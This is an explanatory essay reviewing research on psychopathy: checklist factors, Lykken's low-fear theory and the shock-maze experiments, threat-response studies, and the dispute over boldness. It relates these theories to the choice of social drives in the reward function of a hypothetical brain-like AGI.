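# Theories of the core deficit in psychopathy and what they imply for the social drives of a brain-like AGI

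## What psychopathy is and what a core-deficit theory claims

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour, which people show to different degrees. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of adults with a high level at about 1.2 per cent, compared with up to 25 per cent of prisoners. Psychologists have written about psychopathy since the 1940s but still disagree about its cause. Many suspect that people with psychopathy lack one thing, such as fear of punishment or an aversion to other people's distress, and that their other traits follow from this. Some AI safety researchers have also taken up the question, because an answer would help show which human motives an artificial mind would need in order to care about people.

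*A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* (de Ruiter, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who comes close to the textbook picture of psychopathy. At 35 he was in a secure forensic psychiatric hospital for violent offending. He had assaulted and cheated on several partners and embezzled money from an employer. He took pride in his skill at manipulating people and felt no remorse for anything he had done. His father and older brothers used to hit him with a broom, and he remembered the day in the school yard when he hit another boy and found that he could be a bully too. Most clinical descriptions of psychopathy also include superficial charm and a low tolerance of boredom.

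According to *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (2025), neither DSM-5 nor ICD-10 lists psychopathy as a personality disorder, and the nearest diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder, only partly overlaps with it. Researchers therefore rely on rating scales to assess it.

### The checklist and its two factors

Prisons and forensic hospitals usually assess psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The rater needs the files because a fluent liar can do well in an interview. A total of 30 or more is a common cut-off for high psychopathy, and the patient in the portrait scored 38.

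Most of the items fall into two factors. Factor 1 has eight items on interpersonal and emotional traits; *Psychopathic Traits in Adult versus Adolescent Males* (2024) gives pathological lying, a grandiose sense of self-worth, lack of remorse and shallow affect as examples. Factor 2 has ten items on impulsive and antisocial behaviour, such as stimulation seeking, poor anger control and a varied criminal record. The two items on promiscuity and short marriages belong to neither factor.

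People can therefore pass the cut-off in very different ways. Someone with full marks on Factor 2 and on the two items outside both factors already has 24 points and needs only 6 of the 16 available on Factor 1. Of the 804 imprisoned men whom Radecki and colleagues studied, 178 reached 30, with Factor 1 scores as low as 8 and as high as 16. Men high on Factor 1 reported less concern for others, while men high on Factor 2 reported taking other people's point of view less often. An experiment that compares "psychopaths" with other prisoners is therefore comparing mixed groups, and a theory of callousness should fit Factor 1 scores better than total scores.

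Raters do not always agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *Predicting Institutional Violence* (2025) cites agreement of .87 in research settings, but from .45 to .92 in the field. Researchers also dispute what the concept of psychopathy should include. Some would leave out criminal behaviour, and others disagree about whether to include boldness.

For children, researchers use the term "callous-unemotional traits". Wolters, Eichler and Kratz (2026), in *Validation of the Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions (CAPE)*, list four: lack of remorse or guilt, lack of empathy, unconcern about performance, and shallow or deficient affect. Clinicians assess them by questionnaire or by interviewing the child's main caregiver. A child diagnosed with disruptive behaviour who shows two of the four for more than a year can also receive the label "with limited prosocial emotions". In one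 outpatient study, 21.6 per cent of children qualified for the label, compared with 60 per cent in a study of a detention centre.

Children with callous-unemotional traits matter to the argument because a core deficit should appear early, before years of crime, drugs and prison have had their own effects. Some evidence suggests that it does. The 2025 *Annual Research Review* of early conduct problems reports that callous-unemotional behaviour at age three predicts later callous-unemotional traits and more lasting conduct problems. In one study of low-income families, most children's behaviour improved between the ages of two and four, but the callous-unemotional children's behaviour got worse. Early onset does not prove an inborn cause, because some children develop the traits after maltreatment, usually along with high anxiety.

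### Questionnaires, prison samples and the size of effects

Few students or members of the public have institutional files, so researchers who study them use self-report scales, on which people rate how well statements describe themselves. These ratings can be inaccurate because people may lack insight, and those with psychopathic traits have proved unusually good at falsifying their answers to make a good impression.

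Comparing the two kinds of instrument requires a measure of effect size. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well one quantity predicts another. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. For groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so an r of .20 corresponds to a d of about .41. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) calls r = .20 a medium effect. If half of a sample failed some test, a correlation of .20 between a trait and failure would mean that about 60 in 100 high scorers on the trait failed, compared with 40 in 100 low scorers.

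Total scores on some self-report scales correlate with PCL-R totals at .29 to .44, according to Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*. Agreement is far worse for Factor 1, where some studies find that the two kinds of measure share less than 3 per cent of their variance (r below about .17). Questionnaires and clinicians therefore agree least on the callous traits that a core-deficit theory most needs to explain. The prisoners and undergraduates studied also differ in antisocial behaviour, social background and often psychiatric history, and any of these could change how someone performs in a laboratory.

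Eisenbarth and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the instrument by using only studies in which the same people had both a clinical rating and a self-report score. Only two of 80 candidate studies reported both, and writing to the researchers behind the other 78 brought the total to eight. Across these eight studies, psychopathy showed no reliable relation to performance on emotional tasks with either measure. The correlation was −.03 for clinical ratings and .03 for self-report, a difference well within chance. For Factor 1 alone, it was .02.

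That result is a problem for the view that psychopathy consists in weak emotion, but a smaller one than it appears. The tasks were a mixture that included gambling games and tests of impulse control. The reviewers left out physiological recordings and brain scans because too few studies had them, yet much of the evidence for an emotional deficit comes from those measures. The review also does not settle whether prisoners differ from students, since most of its participants were male offenders. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* is a meta-analysis of a larger body of work, 42 studies on the ability to work out what others think and feel. It found an impairment that did not vary with the type of measure or the population, so the choice of measure may matter less than many researchers have feared. It is still sensible to check who took part in each experiment and who did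 the rating.

### Sweat, startle and two regions of the brain

Skin conductance, measured with electrodes on the fingers, can reveal arousal that a person does not report, because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better and people do not sweat at will. In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, the psychologist James Blair reports on a series of studies in which participants waited through a countdown to an electric shock. Non-psychopathic people responded more and more strongly as the shock approached, whereas psychopathic offenders responded less, and later.

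The startle reflex makes people blink at a sudden loud noise, and they blink harder if they are already looking at something threatening. The threat strengthens the blink less in psychopathic participants and in patients with damage to the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe.

The amygdala is central to learning that something is bad. If a tone repeatedly comes just before a painfully loud noise, an animal soon freezes at the tone alone. Psychologists call this aversive conditioning, and amygdala damage impairs it in animals and humans. Frightened and sad faces also change activity in the amygdala, which is why it features in theories about fear and theories about empathy.

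The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps to bring value and reward into decisions. (Blair writes of the orbital frontal cortex, an overlapping area.) *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case of damage to this area, that of Phineas Gage. Gage was responsible and well liked until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. He kept his speech, memory and intelligence but lost his concern for other people's feelings and for his own commitments. Neurologists came to call such changes "pseudopsychopathy".

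Findings about the shape of these and other regions deserve more caution than the lesion cases. The older literature most often reports reduced grey matter, but often in small samples whose results later work did not replicate. Radecki and colleagues found that higher Factor 1 scores were associated with a larger cortical surface area in their 804 men, which fits poorly with a simple loss of tissue.

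### What a core-deficit theory has to do

*Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* (Astle and Fletcher-Watson, 2020) defines a core deficit as "the shared mechanistic origin" of all the profiles within a diagnostic category. To apply this definition to psychopathy, a theorist has to name one impairment, explain how it produces both the callousness and the impulsivity, and predict at least one result that rival theories do not.

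Blair attributes psychopathy to an amygdala that has functioned poorly since early in life. Children normally learn that hitting is wrong because the victim's crying acts as a punishment, which attaches a bad feeling to hitting. If the amygdala barely responds, no bad feeling attaches, and this is how Blair explains callousness. The same weakness should impair learning from other punishments, so the child keeps repeating acts that have already turned out badly, which looks to an onlooker like poor impulse control. Some researchers had instead blamed the frontal cortex. Blair replies that damage to the orbital frontal cortex leaves aversive conditioning intact, while psychopathic offenders condition poorly, so frontal damage cannot explain their poor conditioning.

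Explanations are rarely this easy to separate. An offender who keeps pressing a button that loses money may not fear the loss, may not notice it while intent on winning, may never have learned which button is the bad one, or may want the wins too much to stop. Each explanation has defenders, and the number of errors alone can't show which is right. The most useful experiments change the task so that each explanation predicts a different number of errors.

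Psychopathy may also have no core deficit. Astle and Fletcher-Watson think that core-deficit theories of developmental disorders survive largely because researchers use highly selected samples and compare cases with controls. Much psychopathy research has the same design. Radecki and colleagues made the customary comparison between men scoring 30 or more and men scoring 20 or less, which left out the 337 men in between and made a continuous trait look like two kinds of person. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026) raises the related possibility that the emotional problems in psychopathy come from several processes.

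A theorist who has identified the right component must still explain what is wrong with it. It may be broken, so that it fails in all circumstances, or it may work normally but at an unusual setting, as some people feel pain or hunger much less than others do. Scheffer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the ability to empathise and the motivation to do so. Earlier studies had shown that patients with ventromedial damage are poor at reading emotions, yet 13 such patients chose to share a stranger's feelings on 47 per cent of trials, compared with 44 per cent for patients with damage elsewhere and 37 per cent for healthy people. With groups this small the comparison is only suggestive, but it illustrates how someone could be poor at empathising and still be motivated to do it.

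In practice, it can be hard to tell a mechanism with a low setting from a broken one. Blair offered three explanations of a weak amygdala: too little input about pain, cells that fire too seldom, or cells that cannot strengthen their connections. The first two resemble a low setting and the third a broken part, and Blair doubted that anyone would soon tell them apart. Psychopathy varies by degree, but this does not help much because damage does too. A better test is to give clear instructions, a stronger signal or a larger stake, which should make a mechanism with a low setting respond but have little effect on a broken one.

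### Why a designer of a brain-like AGI would care

Each theory implies an essential component, meaning the part of human motivation whose loss alone would produce callous behaviour if the theory is right. Having this component may not be enough to make someone kind.

The idea matters for the design of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would have abilities as broad as a human's and use the brain's learning algorithms. Programmers would also give it a reward function, a rule that scores what happens and so determines what the system learns to want. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that the human counterpart of this rule sits in the hypothalamus and brainstem as innate drives, which are genetically specified circuits that issue reward or punishment. For example, one group of cells in the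 hypothalamus reacts to undernourishment by producing hunger and making food rewarding. Byrnes expects social motives to depend on similar circuits, including a drive to feel liked or admired, which varies widely between people and seems to be essentially absent in some psychopaths. This is still a conjecture in humans, and Byrnes supports it with rodent studies and everyday observation.

A machine would inherit none of these circuits from evolution. Programmers would write the reward function by hand, and any social drive they omitted would be missing. They would have to choose which drives to include, since few people want an AGI that craves status, and the theories of psychopathy imply very different choices. If the essential component is fear of punishment, a strong enough penalty signal might work, and it would need no information about anyone's feelings. If the component is an aversion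 to other people's distress, the reward function must somehow detect that another person is suffering. The programmers can't just connect it to the system's concept of suffering, because the system will have learned that concept itself and stored it without a label.

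## The shock maze of 1957 and the low-fear theory

Much of the laboratory work on psychopathy goes back to a dissertation published in 1957 by the American psychologist David Lykken. Lykken took his idea of the psychopath from Hervey Cleckley, a psychiatrist who had described a group of inpatients in 1941. These patients stayed calm in situations that make most people anxious, and they learned little from punishment (*Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy*, 2026). Lykken proposed that their calm explained why they learned so little. According to his low-fear theory, children with a weak fear of punishment are hard to socialise and can develop psychopathy as a result.

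### The maze, the buzzer and the questionnaire

Lykken compared prisoners who fitted Cleckley's description with anxious criminals and with people who were not criminals. Each person worked through a "mental maze" that Lykken had built from pinball-machine parts, with four levers and a sequence of 20 choices. At each choice, one lever was correct and moved the person on to the next choice. The other three were wrong, and one of them also gave a strong electric shock. Each person went through the same sequence 20 times.

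Blain (1974), in *Avoidance-Learning Deficits in Criminal Offenders*, distinguishes the manifest task in this design, learning the route, from the latent task, making one's mistakes on the levers that gave no shock. Someone who picked wrong levers at random would get a shock on one mistake in three, while someone who had come to fear certain levers would get fewer shocks, even before knowing the route. Lykken did not tell participants about the latent task because people like to do well at tasks they know about. If he had told them to avoid the shocks, they might have done so for the satisfaction of succeeding and not out of fear.

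All three groups learned the route equally fast. The anxious criminals and the non-criminals also learned to avoid the shocks, but the psychopathic prisoners were poor at it. They could learn and were trying, so neither low intelligence nor boredom explains the result. Their deficit was in passive avoidance, which means learning to withhold a response that has brought punishment.

Lykken also tried to measure fear directly. He sounded a buzzer, followed it with a shock, and recorded skin conductance to see whether people would begin to sweat at the buzzer. The psychologist Don Fowles writes in *SPR Award, 1998* (1998), the Society for Psychophysiological Research's award citation for Lykken, that the psychopathic group sweated less in anticipation of the shock. Blain instead reports that the psychopaths in the dissertation reacted slightly more than normal people, though the difference was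 within chance, and that Lykken himself warned that problems of method made the recordings hard to interpret. The maze result is therefore the firmer of the two 1957 findings. The evidence for reduced sweating comes mainly from later studies, in which Robert Hare and others repeatedly found weak anticipation of shock.

For the third measure, Lykken wrote a questionnaire. He thought existing anxiety scales measured neuroticism, a general tendency to feel bad, and he wanted to measure how much anxiety changes behavior. Scores on his questionnaire were more closely related to poor conditioning than scores on the most popular anxiety scale of the time. Some of its items were later used in a measure of constraint, a trait that covers self-control, avoidance of danger and traditional values. Constraint is uncorrelated with how stressed, alienated or aggressive people are. "Fear" in Lykken's theory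 is therefore narrower than worry or unhappiness, and someone who often feels stressed can still have little fear of danger.

### From weak fear to a weak conscience

The theory assumes that children learn to behave through fear and relief. Suppose a boy grabs his sister's toy and his father shouts at him. After a few repetitions, the thought of grabbing frightens him a little. When he holds back, the fear subsides, and the relief makes him more likely to hold back next time. Eventually he leaves the toy alone even when his father is out of the house. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer had set out these two steps, learning the fear and then being rewarded by relief, as a general theory of avoidance in the 1940s. On this view, a conscience is largely a collection of learned fears, and it works without any calculation about the chance of getting caught.

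If the first step is weak, the later steps are weakened too. When the father shouts, the boy isn't frightened, so he associates grabbing only with the pleasure of having the toy. The psychologist Patrick Sylvers describes such a child in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Fear Deficit a Harbinger of Future Psychopaths?*: "you don't really respond appropriately because you're not scared". Weak fear would also explain the impulsivity. Fear of the consequences usually helps people resist temptation, so someone without that fear would give in more easily, even if their desires were no stronger than anyone else's.

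Weak fear explains callousness less easily. It can explain why a man doesn't hesitate to hurt someone, but less obviously why he feels no pity or remorse afterwards. Sylvers suggests an explanation close to Blair's, in which most children who hurt a playmate see the frightened face and learn to back off. But a child can learn this only if he finds the face unpleasant to look at. The explanation then depends on an aversion to other people's distress rather than on fear of punishment, and that aversion is the basis of a rival theory.

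Lykken thought that fearless children could still turn out well. In a 1995 book he argued that punishment is only one way to bring up a child, and *Psychopathy and Pride* (2018) reconstructs the alternative he had in mind, in which warm parents reward good behaviour. Their child comes to see himself as good and competent and later behaves well to keep that opinion of himself, so pride motivates him as guilt motivates other people. Lykken thought that heroes and psychopaths might share the same inherited fearlessness and differ mainly in upbringing. He reserved the word "sociopath" for people whose criminality came from bad parenting and other parts of their environment rather than from an unusual temperament.

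Some studies of children support him. Grazyna Kochanska and colleagues followed children over time in two studies and found that fearless children tended not to respond well to discipline, and that a good relationship with a parent might socialise them more effectively. Among girls aged seven and eight with strong callous-unemotional traits, those with warmer parents had fewer conduct problems, and a study of boys aged four to twelve found a similar pattern. It is uncertain whether warmth reduces conduct problems, because parents also find it easier to be warm to a well-behaved child.

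*Psychopathy and Pride* tested the hypothesis on 339 American adults, using online questionnaires about their traits, upbringing and behaviour. Good parenting did not alter the relation between psychopathic traits and either good or bad conduct. Pride in real achievements strengthened the link between fearless traits and an inspiring style of leadership, but not the links between those traits and heroism or antisocial behaviour. These results gave Lykken little support, though a survey of middle-aged volunteers about their own childhoods is a weak test of a claim about raising fearless infants.

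### Repeating the maze

Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané repeated the maze experiment in 1964 and found the same deficit. When they gave their participants adrenaline, the psychopathic prisoners began to avoid the shocks. If the drug works by raising arousal, the prisoners' fear mechanism seems to be set low rather than broken. However, Schachter and Latané also recorded the heart rates of eight participants, and those whose hearts reacted most strongly to adrenaline were the ones who had failed to avoid shocks without it. This fits badly with the idea that psychopaths' bodies react sluggishly.

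Another 1964 experiment, by Schoenherr, failed to reproduce the deficit. Schoenherr changed the maze so that people could escape a shock only by giving up a response they had already learned was correct. Psychopathic and normal participants did equally well. Blain objects that this put everyone in a double bind, so their equal scores are weak evidence of who can learn to avoid punishment. When Schoenherr let people choose which maze pattern to perform, the psychopathic participants failed to avoid the one in which they had received shocks.

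The variation that most weakened the theory was Schmauk's 1970 study, which used a modified version of the maze. Each participant risked one of three punishments: a shock, hearing the experimenter say "wrong", or losing money. When the punishment was a shock or a rebuke, low-anxious psychopathic prisoners sweated less than the comparison group before pressing a lever, and they learned less well which levers to avoid. When money was at stake, both differences disappeared. People who cannot learn from punishment should fail with all three, but these men learned well enough when the punishment mattered to them.

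A defender of Lykken could reply that losing coins is not frightening. It takes away something a person wants, so people may learn from it through their interest in reward, which the theory takes to be normal in psychopaths. This reply saves the theory but narrows it, because much of the punishment in adult life consists of losing money, freedom or opportunities. *Autonomic Responsivity During Passive Avoidance in Incarcerated Psychopaths* (Arnett, Howland and colleagues, 1993) also lists faults in Schmauk's experiment. Schmauk identified psychopaths with a questionnaire scale of doubtful validity among offenders, and compared them with people who were not in prison.

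Arnett and colleagues corrected both faults. They tested 31 prisoners who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R and 32 who scored 22 or less. The men saw eight three-digit numbers in varying order and had to learn by trial and error which four won ten cents when they pressed a button and which four lost ten cents. After a loss, the psychopathic men's hearts sped up less than the other men's and they had fewer sweat responses, though both differences were statistically marginal. The researchers had expected the opposite for heart rate and no difference in sweating, so these results count in Lykken's favour. But the psychopathic men learned to avoid the losing numbers as well as the other men did. If their bodies really did react weakly to punishment, this did not stop them learning from it, contrary to the theory.

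The timing of the task may explain the discrepancy. Arnett and colleagues left 8 to 14 seconds between trials to record the men's reactions, and in earlier work a forced pause of five seconds had been enough to remove impulsive responding in psychopaths. A pause should not give a person fear that he lacks, but it might give him time to notice what has just happened, which is how the attention theory explains such results.

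Blain reversed the procedure, selecting prisoners by how they performed in the maze and then comparing their signs of psychopathy. One group failed to avoid shocks but improved after an injection of adrenaline, and the other avoided shocks from the start. The first group showed no more signs of psychopathy than the second, though it should have contained more psychopaths if poor avoidance were the root of psychopathy. Its members also failed to avoid losing money, unlike Schmauk's psychopaths. Blain worked before the Psychopathy Checklist existed, so the assessments may have missed a real difference. Even so, poor avoidance in prisoners is evidently not a reliable mark of psychopathy.

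### Waiting for pain

Hare's countdown experiments, in which psychopathic offenders sweated less and later than other people as a shock approached, grew out of Lykken's work. Hare suggested in 1965 that fear rises along an unusually steep curve in psychopathy, so a threat produces little fear until it is very near. A countdown makes this curve visible because sweating can be measured throughout the wait. His idea fits ordinary crime rather well, since any benefit from a theft is immediate and prison is months away. It also implies a milder deficit than Lykken's theory does, because a person with a steep curve can still be afraid, but too late for the fear to stop him.

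Arnett and colleagues, reviewing the earlier studies, note that psychopathic offenders' hearts sped up as much as other people's before a punishment, and sometimes more. This would be unexpected if the men were simply indifferent to the coming shock. Hare later interpreted the fast heartbeat as part of a defence that dulls the impact of an unpleasant event, which would mean that psychopathic people detect the threat and then cope with it unusually well.

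The shock may also hurt them less. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* describes studies of the general public in which people with strong psychopathic traits tolerated more pain and had weaker neural responses to it. In 1972, Hare found that male prisoners with many psychopathic features sweated less than others when they received an injection. If a shock hurts such people less, even a normal learning system would produce less fear of it. An experimenter could check this by adjusting the shock until everyone found it equally painful. Without that adjustment, weak anticipation of the shock could reflect either a deficit in fear or reduced pain.

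### Startle, brain scans and childhood

Christopher Patrick and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 1993 by using pictures in place of shocks. They measured the startle blink while offenders looked at unpleasant ones. These pictures failed to strengthen the blink in psychopathic offenders, especially in men with very high scores on Factor 1. The experiment involved no learning or punishment, so the weakness seems to lie in the defensive reflex itself. Later studies found that the size of this deficit depends on what the person is paying attention to.

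In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* (2005), Niels Birbaumer and colleagues returned to conditioning and added brain scans. They recruited ten psychopathic offenders, who were on bail or parole, and ten healthy men of similar age and education. All the men saw neutral faces, some of which came just before a painful pressure. In the healthy men, the faces that predicted pain produced more activity in the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and two other regions involved in emotion. These men also began to sweat at those faces and to rate them as more unpleasant. The psychopathic men showed no significant activity in the same regions, and they did not sweat at the faces or come to rate them as more unpleasant.

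They knew which faces came before the pain, since their ratings of that connection were normal, but they had not acquired the feeling that usually comes with that knowledge. This strongly supports the first step in Lykken's chain and matches the clinical impression of people who can explain exactly why an act is risky and then do it. But the groups were very small, and with ten men, "no significant activity" may only mean activity too weak to detect. The comparison men were also not offenders, so drug use or life in prison could account for some of the difference.

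Studies that begin in childhood deal with part of this problem because they test children before any of them could have been to prison. In one, adults who reported many psychopathic traits at 28 had shown less fear and less restraint at age three. Gao, Raine and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime*, linked poor fear conditioning early in life to later offending. In both studies, weak fear came first, as Lykken's theory requires. Neither shows that weak fear causes callousness in particular, because many criminals are not psychopaths.

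### Reacting to a threat and feeling afraid

Researchers had meanwhile been using the word "fear" for several things. *The Fear Factor* explains a distinction from a 2016 review by Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Erik Bulten and Inti Brazil. Fear has an automatic part, in which the body responds to a threat by sweating, freezing or startling, and a conscious part, in which the person recognises the danger and feels bad about it. Lykken's buzzer and Patrick's pictures tested the automatic part, yet many people concluded from the results that psychopaths do not feel afraid.

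When Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues combined the published results, they found better evidence for a problem with the automatic part. Hoppenbrouwers told Vice that the studies pointed to deficits in detecting and responding to threats "rather than reduced experience of fear". The effects were small, according to *Psychopathy and Pride*. In other experiments, psychopathic participants reported feeling stressed even though their bodies reacted less than other people's.

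This finding weakens the popular idea of the fearless psychopath more than it weakens Lykken's theory. His theory requires a signal that arrives early enough to stop an action, and the automatic reaction is more likely to be that signal, since a conscious feeling may come too late. The finding does make "low fear" a misleading name, because a person whose automatic reaction to threat is slow could still be frightened fairly often once he has got himself into trouble.

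Newer tests of threat detection have had conflicting results. Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017) found in *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* that people with strong psychopathic traits did not turn their attention more quickly when a fearful face appeared. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (2024) compared how quickly 21 psychopathic offenders and 43 other people reacted to fearful and other faces, and found no specific difficulty with the fearful ones. The data were about five times more probable if psychopathy did not change the effect of expression on reaction time than if it did. Fearful faces are an awkward test of Lykken's theory because they show someone else's fear and do not signal punishment.

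The 2025 paper *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* reports that people with stronger psychopathic traits tended to approach frightening material and to judge it in a way that suggests they enjoyed the fear. If so, some of them may have a working fear response and enjoy it, rather than having a weak one. Weak fear and enjoyable fear would both fail to deter a person, but they would call for different explanations. Enjoying fear is closer to thrill seeking than to Lykken's idea of a child who is not scared.

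### Which part of psychopathy goes with weak reactions to threat

Lykken wanted a single deficit to explain both callousness and reckless antisocial behaviour. If he was right, weak reactions to threat should accompany both factors of the PCL-R. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) checked this by combining studies of male offenders. It included only studies that measured physiological responses to threat, such as startle or skin conductance, and used clinicians' ratings of psychopathy.

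| PCL-R score | Studies | Men | Correlation with the response to threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 (interpersonal and emotional) | 12 | 1,112 | −.22 |
| Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial) | 9 | 801 | −.005 |

In all twelve studies, men with higher Factor 1 scores reacted less to threat, and the relation was statistically significant in nine. Such agreement is rare in psychopathy research. The total score correlated only −.05 with reaction to threat, which helps explain why experiments that compare "psychopaths" with other prisoners so often produce conflicting results.

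Kozhuharova and colleagues conclude that their results do not fit easily into the low-fear model. Men with high Factor 2 scores reacted to threats just as strongly as men with low ones, even though Factor 2 measures rash, repeated crime, which weak fear of punishment should best explain. Weak reactions went instead with callousness and manipulation, which Lykken's theory has more trouble explaining. Kozhuharova and colleagues prefer a model with two separate causes, in which a weak response to threat contributes to the emotional traits and poor self-control contributes to the antisocial ones.

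The Factor 2 result is somewhat uncertain. All the participants were offenders, so the sample lacked men with very little antisocial behaviour, and a narrow range of scores can hide a correlation. The average also omits some studies that reported the relation only as "non-significant" and gave no figure, although including them would probably have left it near zero.

The Factor 1 correlation of −.22 is also small. If half of all offenders reacted weakly to threats, it would mean that about 61 in 100 men with high Factor 1 scores did so, compared with 39 in 100 men with low scores. At that correlation, many callous men react normally to threats, and many men who react weakly are not especially callous. The true relation is probably stronger, because recordings of sweat and blinks are noisy, but it would have to be much stronger for weak fear to be the main source of callousness.

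### Fearless people who are kind

Lykken's theory treats fear of consequences as the essential component, and nothing about that fear is specifically social. Other people matter in the theory as a source of punishment, so a child whose restraint came entirely from learned fear would leave his sister's toys alone for the same reason he leaves a hot stove alone. He would have no reason to avoid a harmful act that nobody had ever punished and that resembled nothing he had learned to fear.

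Many fearless people are kind, however. Firefighters and rescuers go towards danger to help strangers, and strong fear would make such work harder. Many children with marked callous-unemotional traits never develop a conduct disorder. In Blain's experiment, the prisoners who had failed to learn to avoid shocks to themselves could still work with a partner on a cooperative task and learn to avoid punishments that fell on another person. These men had not been picked for psychopathy, so the result isn't direct evidence about psychopaths, but it suggests that people can fail to protect themselves from punishment and still learn to protect somebody else.

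Lykken's answer to this objection is the fearless child whose parents raise him through affection and pride. But if such a child can grow up decent, then losing the fear of consequences is not enough to make a person callous, and fear does not meet the definition of an essential component. The child who becomes a psychopath must also lack something else. On Lykken's own account, that would be his parents' warmth, or the capacity to enjoy it and to care what they think of him, and those are social motives.

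## The dispute over whether boldness belongs to psychopathy

If a fearless child can grow up decent, fearlessness and callousness should also be separable in adults. Much of the evidence for this comes from the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI), a questionnaire that the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and a colleague published in 1996 to measure psychopathic traits in people who are not criminals. Its results started a still unsettled argument about whether boldness is part of psychopathy.

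### Two unrelated traits in one questionnaire

People who take the PPI rate 187 statements on a scale from "false" to "true", which gives them scores on eight subscales. Researchers then group the subscales whose scores rise and fall together. One group usually consists of Social Influence, Fearlessness and Stress Immunity. Their combined score is called fearless dominance, and a high scorer is persuasive, likes danger and stays calm under pressure. Another four subscales cover poor planning, rebelliousness, a readiness to use people and a habit of blaming others. These make up self-centred impulsivity, which some researchers call impulsive antisociality. The eighth subscale, Coldheartedness, covers callousness and a lack of guilt. It fits neither group, so many studies leave it out, which makes them less useful for studying callousness.

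Miller and Lynam (2011), in *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, combined results from 61 samples. Fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity correlated with each other at only .05, so knowing how bold people are says almost nothing about how impulsive and exploitative they are. The two also had very different correlations with other measures:

| Measure | Fearless dominance | Self-centred impulsivity |
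|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | .12 | .36 |
| Aggression | −.04 | .42 |
| Empathy | −.09 | −.23 |
| Anxiety | −.35 | .25 |
| Positive emotionality | .46 | −.12 |
| Factor 1 of other psychopathy scales | .23 | .38 |
| Factor 2 of other psychopathy scales | .07 | .56 |

Positive emotionality, a tendency towards good moods and sociability, is the closest measure in the table to well-being. The adults in *Psychopathy and Pride* showed the same pattern more strongly. Their fearless dominance correlated with self-esteem and two measures of healthy pride at between .56 and .69.

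The empathy figures matter most here. If half of all people had low empathy, a correlation of −.09 between boldness and empathy would mean that about 55 in 100 bold people had low empathy, compared with 45 in 100 timid people. Impulsivity was a better predictor than boldness even for Factor 1, which is supposed to capture the emotional side of psychopathy.

### The case against boldness

Miller and Lynam concluded that fearless dominance is mostly "stable extraversion", meaning that high scorers are outgoing and rarely upset. They resemble people with high happiness and self-esteem scores more than they resemble psychopaths. A personality disorder is supposed to cause serious trouble for the person or others, so a trait that barely predicts harm and goes with good adjustment cannot be at the core of one. At most, the trait might describe the style of some people who are psychopathic for other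 reasons.

Defenders of boldness had argued that it captures what Cleckley called the "mask of sanity", the healthy appearance that hides a psychopath's problems. Miller and Lynam reply that a mask must hide something. Cleckley's patients were charming, but their lives were also a wreck, and a high score on fearless dominance gives no reason to expect such problems. Cleckley compared psychopathy with 11 conditions that a doctor might confuse it with, and a healthy, well-adjusted personality was not among them. Successful psychopaths also seem to be more than merely bold. Psychologists and lawyers who rated such people described them as more conscientious than criminal psychopaths but still hostile and dishonest.

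### The defence

In *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*, Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues (2012) replied that the critics' argument was circular, because defining psychopathy as harmful excludes any healthy trait from it, regardless of the data. They compared psychopathy with hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. Scores on one part of a hypomania questionnaire correlate .29 with well-being, yet nobody proposes removing confidence and energy from the description of hypomania.

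The view that boldness belongs to psychopathy also had plenty of support in the older clinical literature. Cleckley wrote that the typical psychopath "looks like the real thing", and even authors with a much harsher picture of psychopathy thought such people had little anxiety. Lilienfeld and colleagues argue that without boldness, it is hard to explain why so many victims find psychopaths appealing, and that a psychopath as the critics describe one would make "a spectacularly unsuccessful con artist".

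This is a good argument for including poise but a weaker one for including fearlessness. According to *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, Cleckley never treated fearlessness as a major sign of psychopathy. He noted that his patients were free of troublesome anxiety, but many people without such anxiety still fear real dangers, such as fast cars and prison.

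Boldness might also separate psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder, whose criteria omit charm and grandiosity. In one study, prisoners who met the PCL-R cut-off fell into a calm group and an aggressive, easily upset group. The calm men scored higher on fearless dominance than the aggressive men (d = .88) and than prisoners who were not psychopathic (d = .73). A second study, of offenders with antisocial personality disorder, found a similar difference between calm psychopaths and offenders without psychopathy. These findings are partly circular, because the researchers used anxiety as one basis for sorting people, and fearless dominance includes low anxiety. But Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a further analysis by Poythress and Hall that used only the social influence subscale. The calm psychopaths in the second study still scored higher than the non-psychopathic offenders (d =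 .64).

Boldness therefore helps to identify one kind of psychopath. But the same result counts against treating boldness as the core of psychopathy, because the aggressive men also passed the cut-off for psychopathy and were much less bold.

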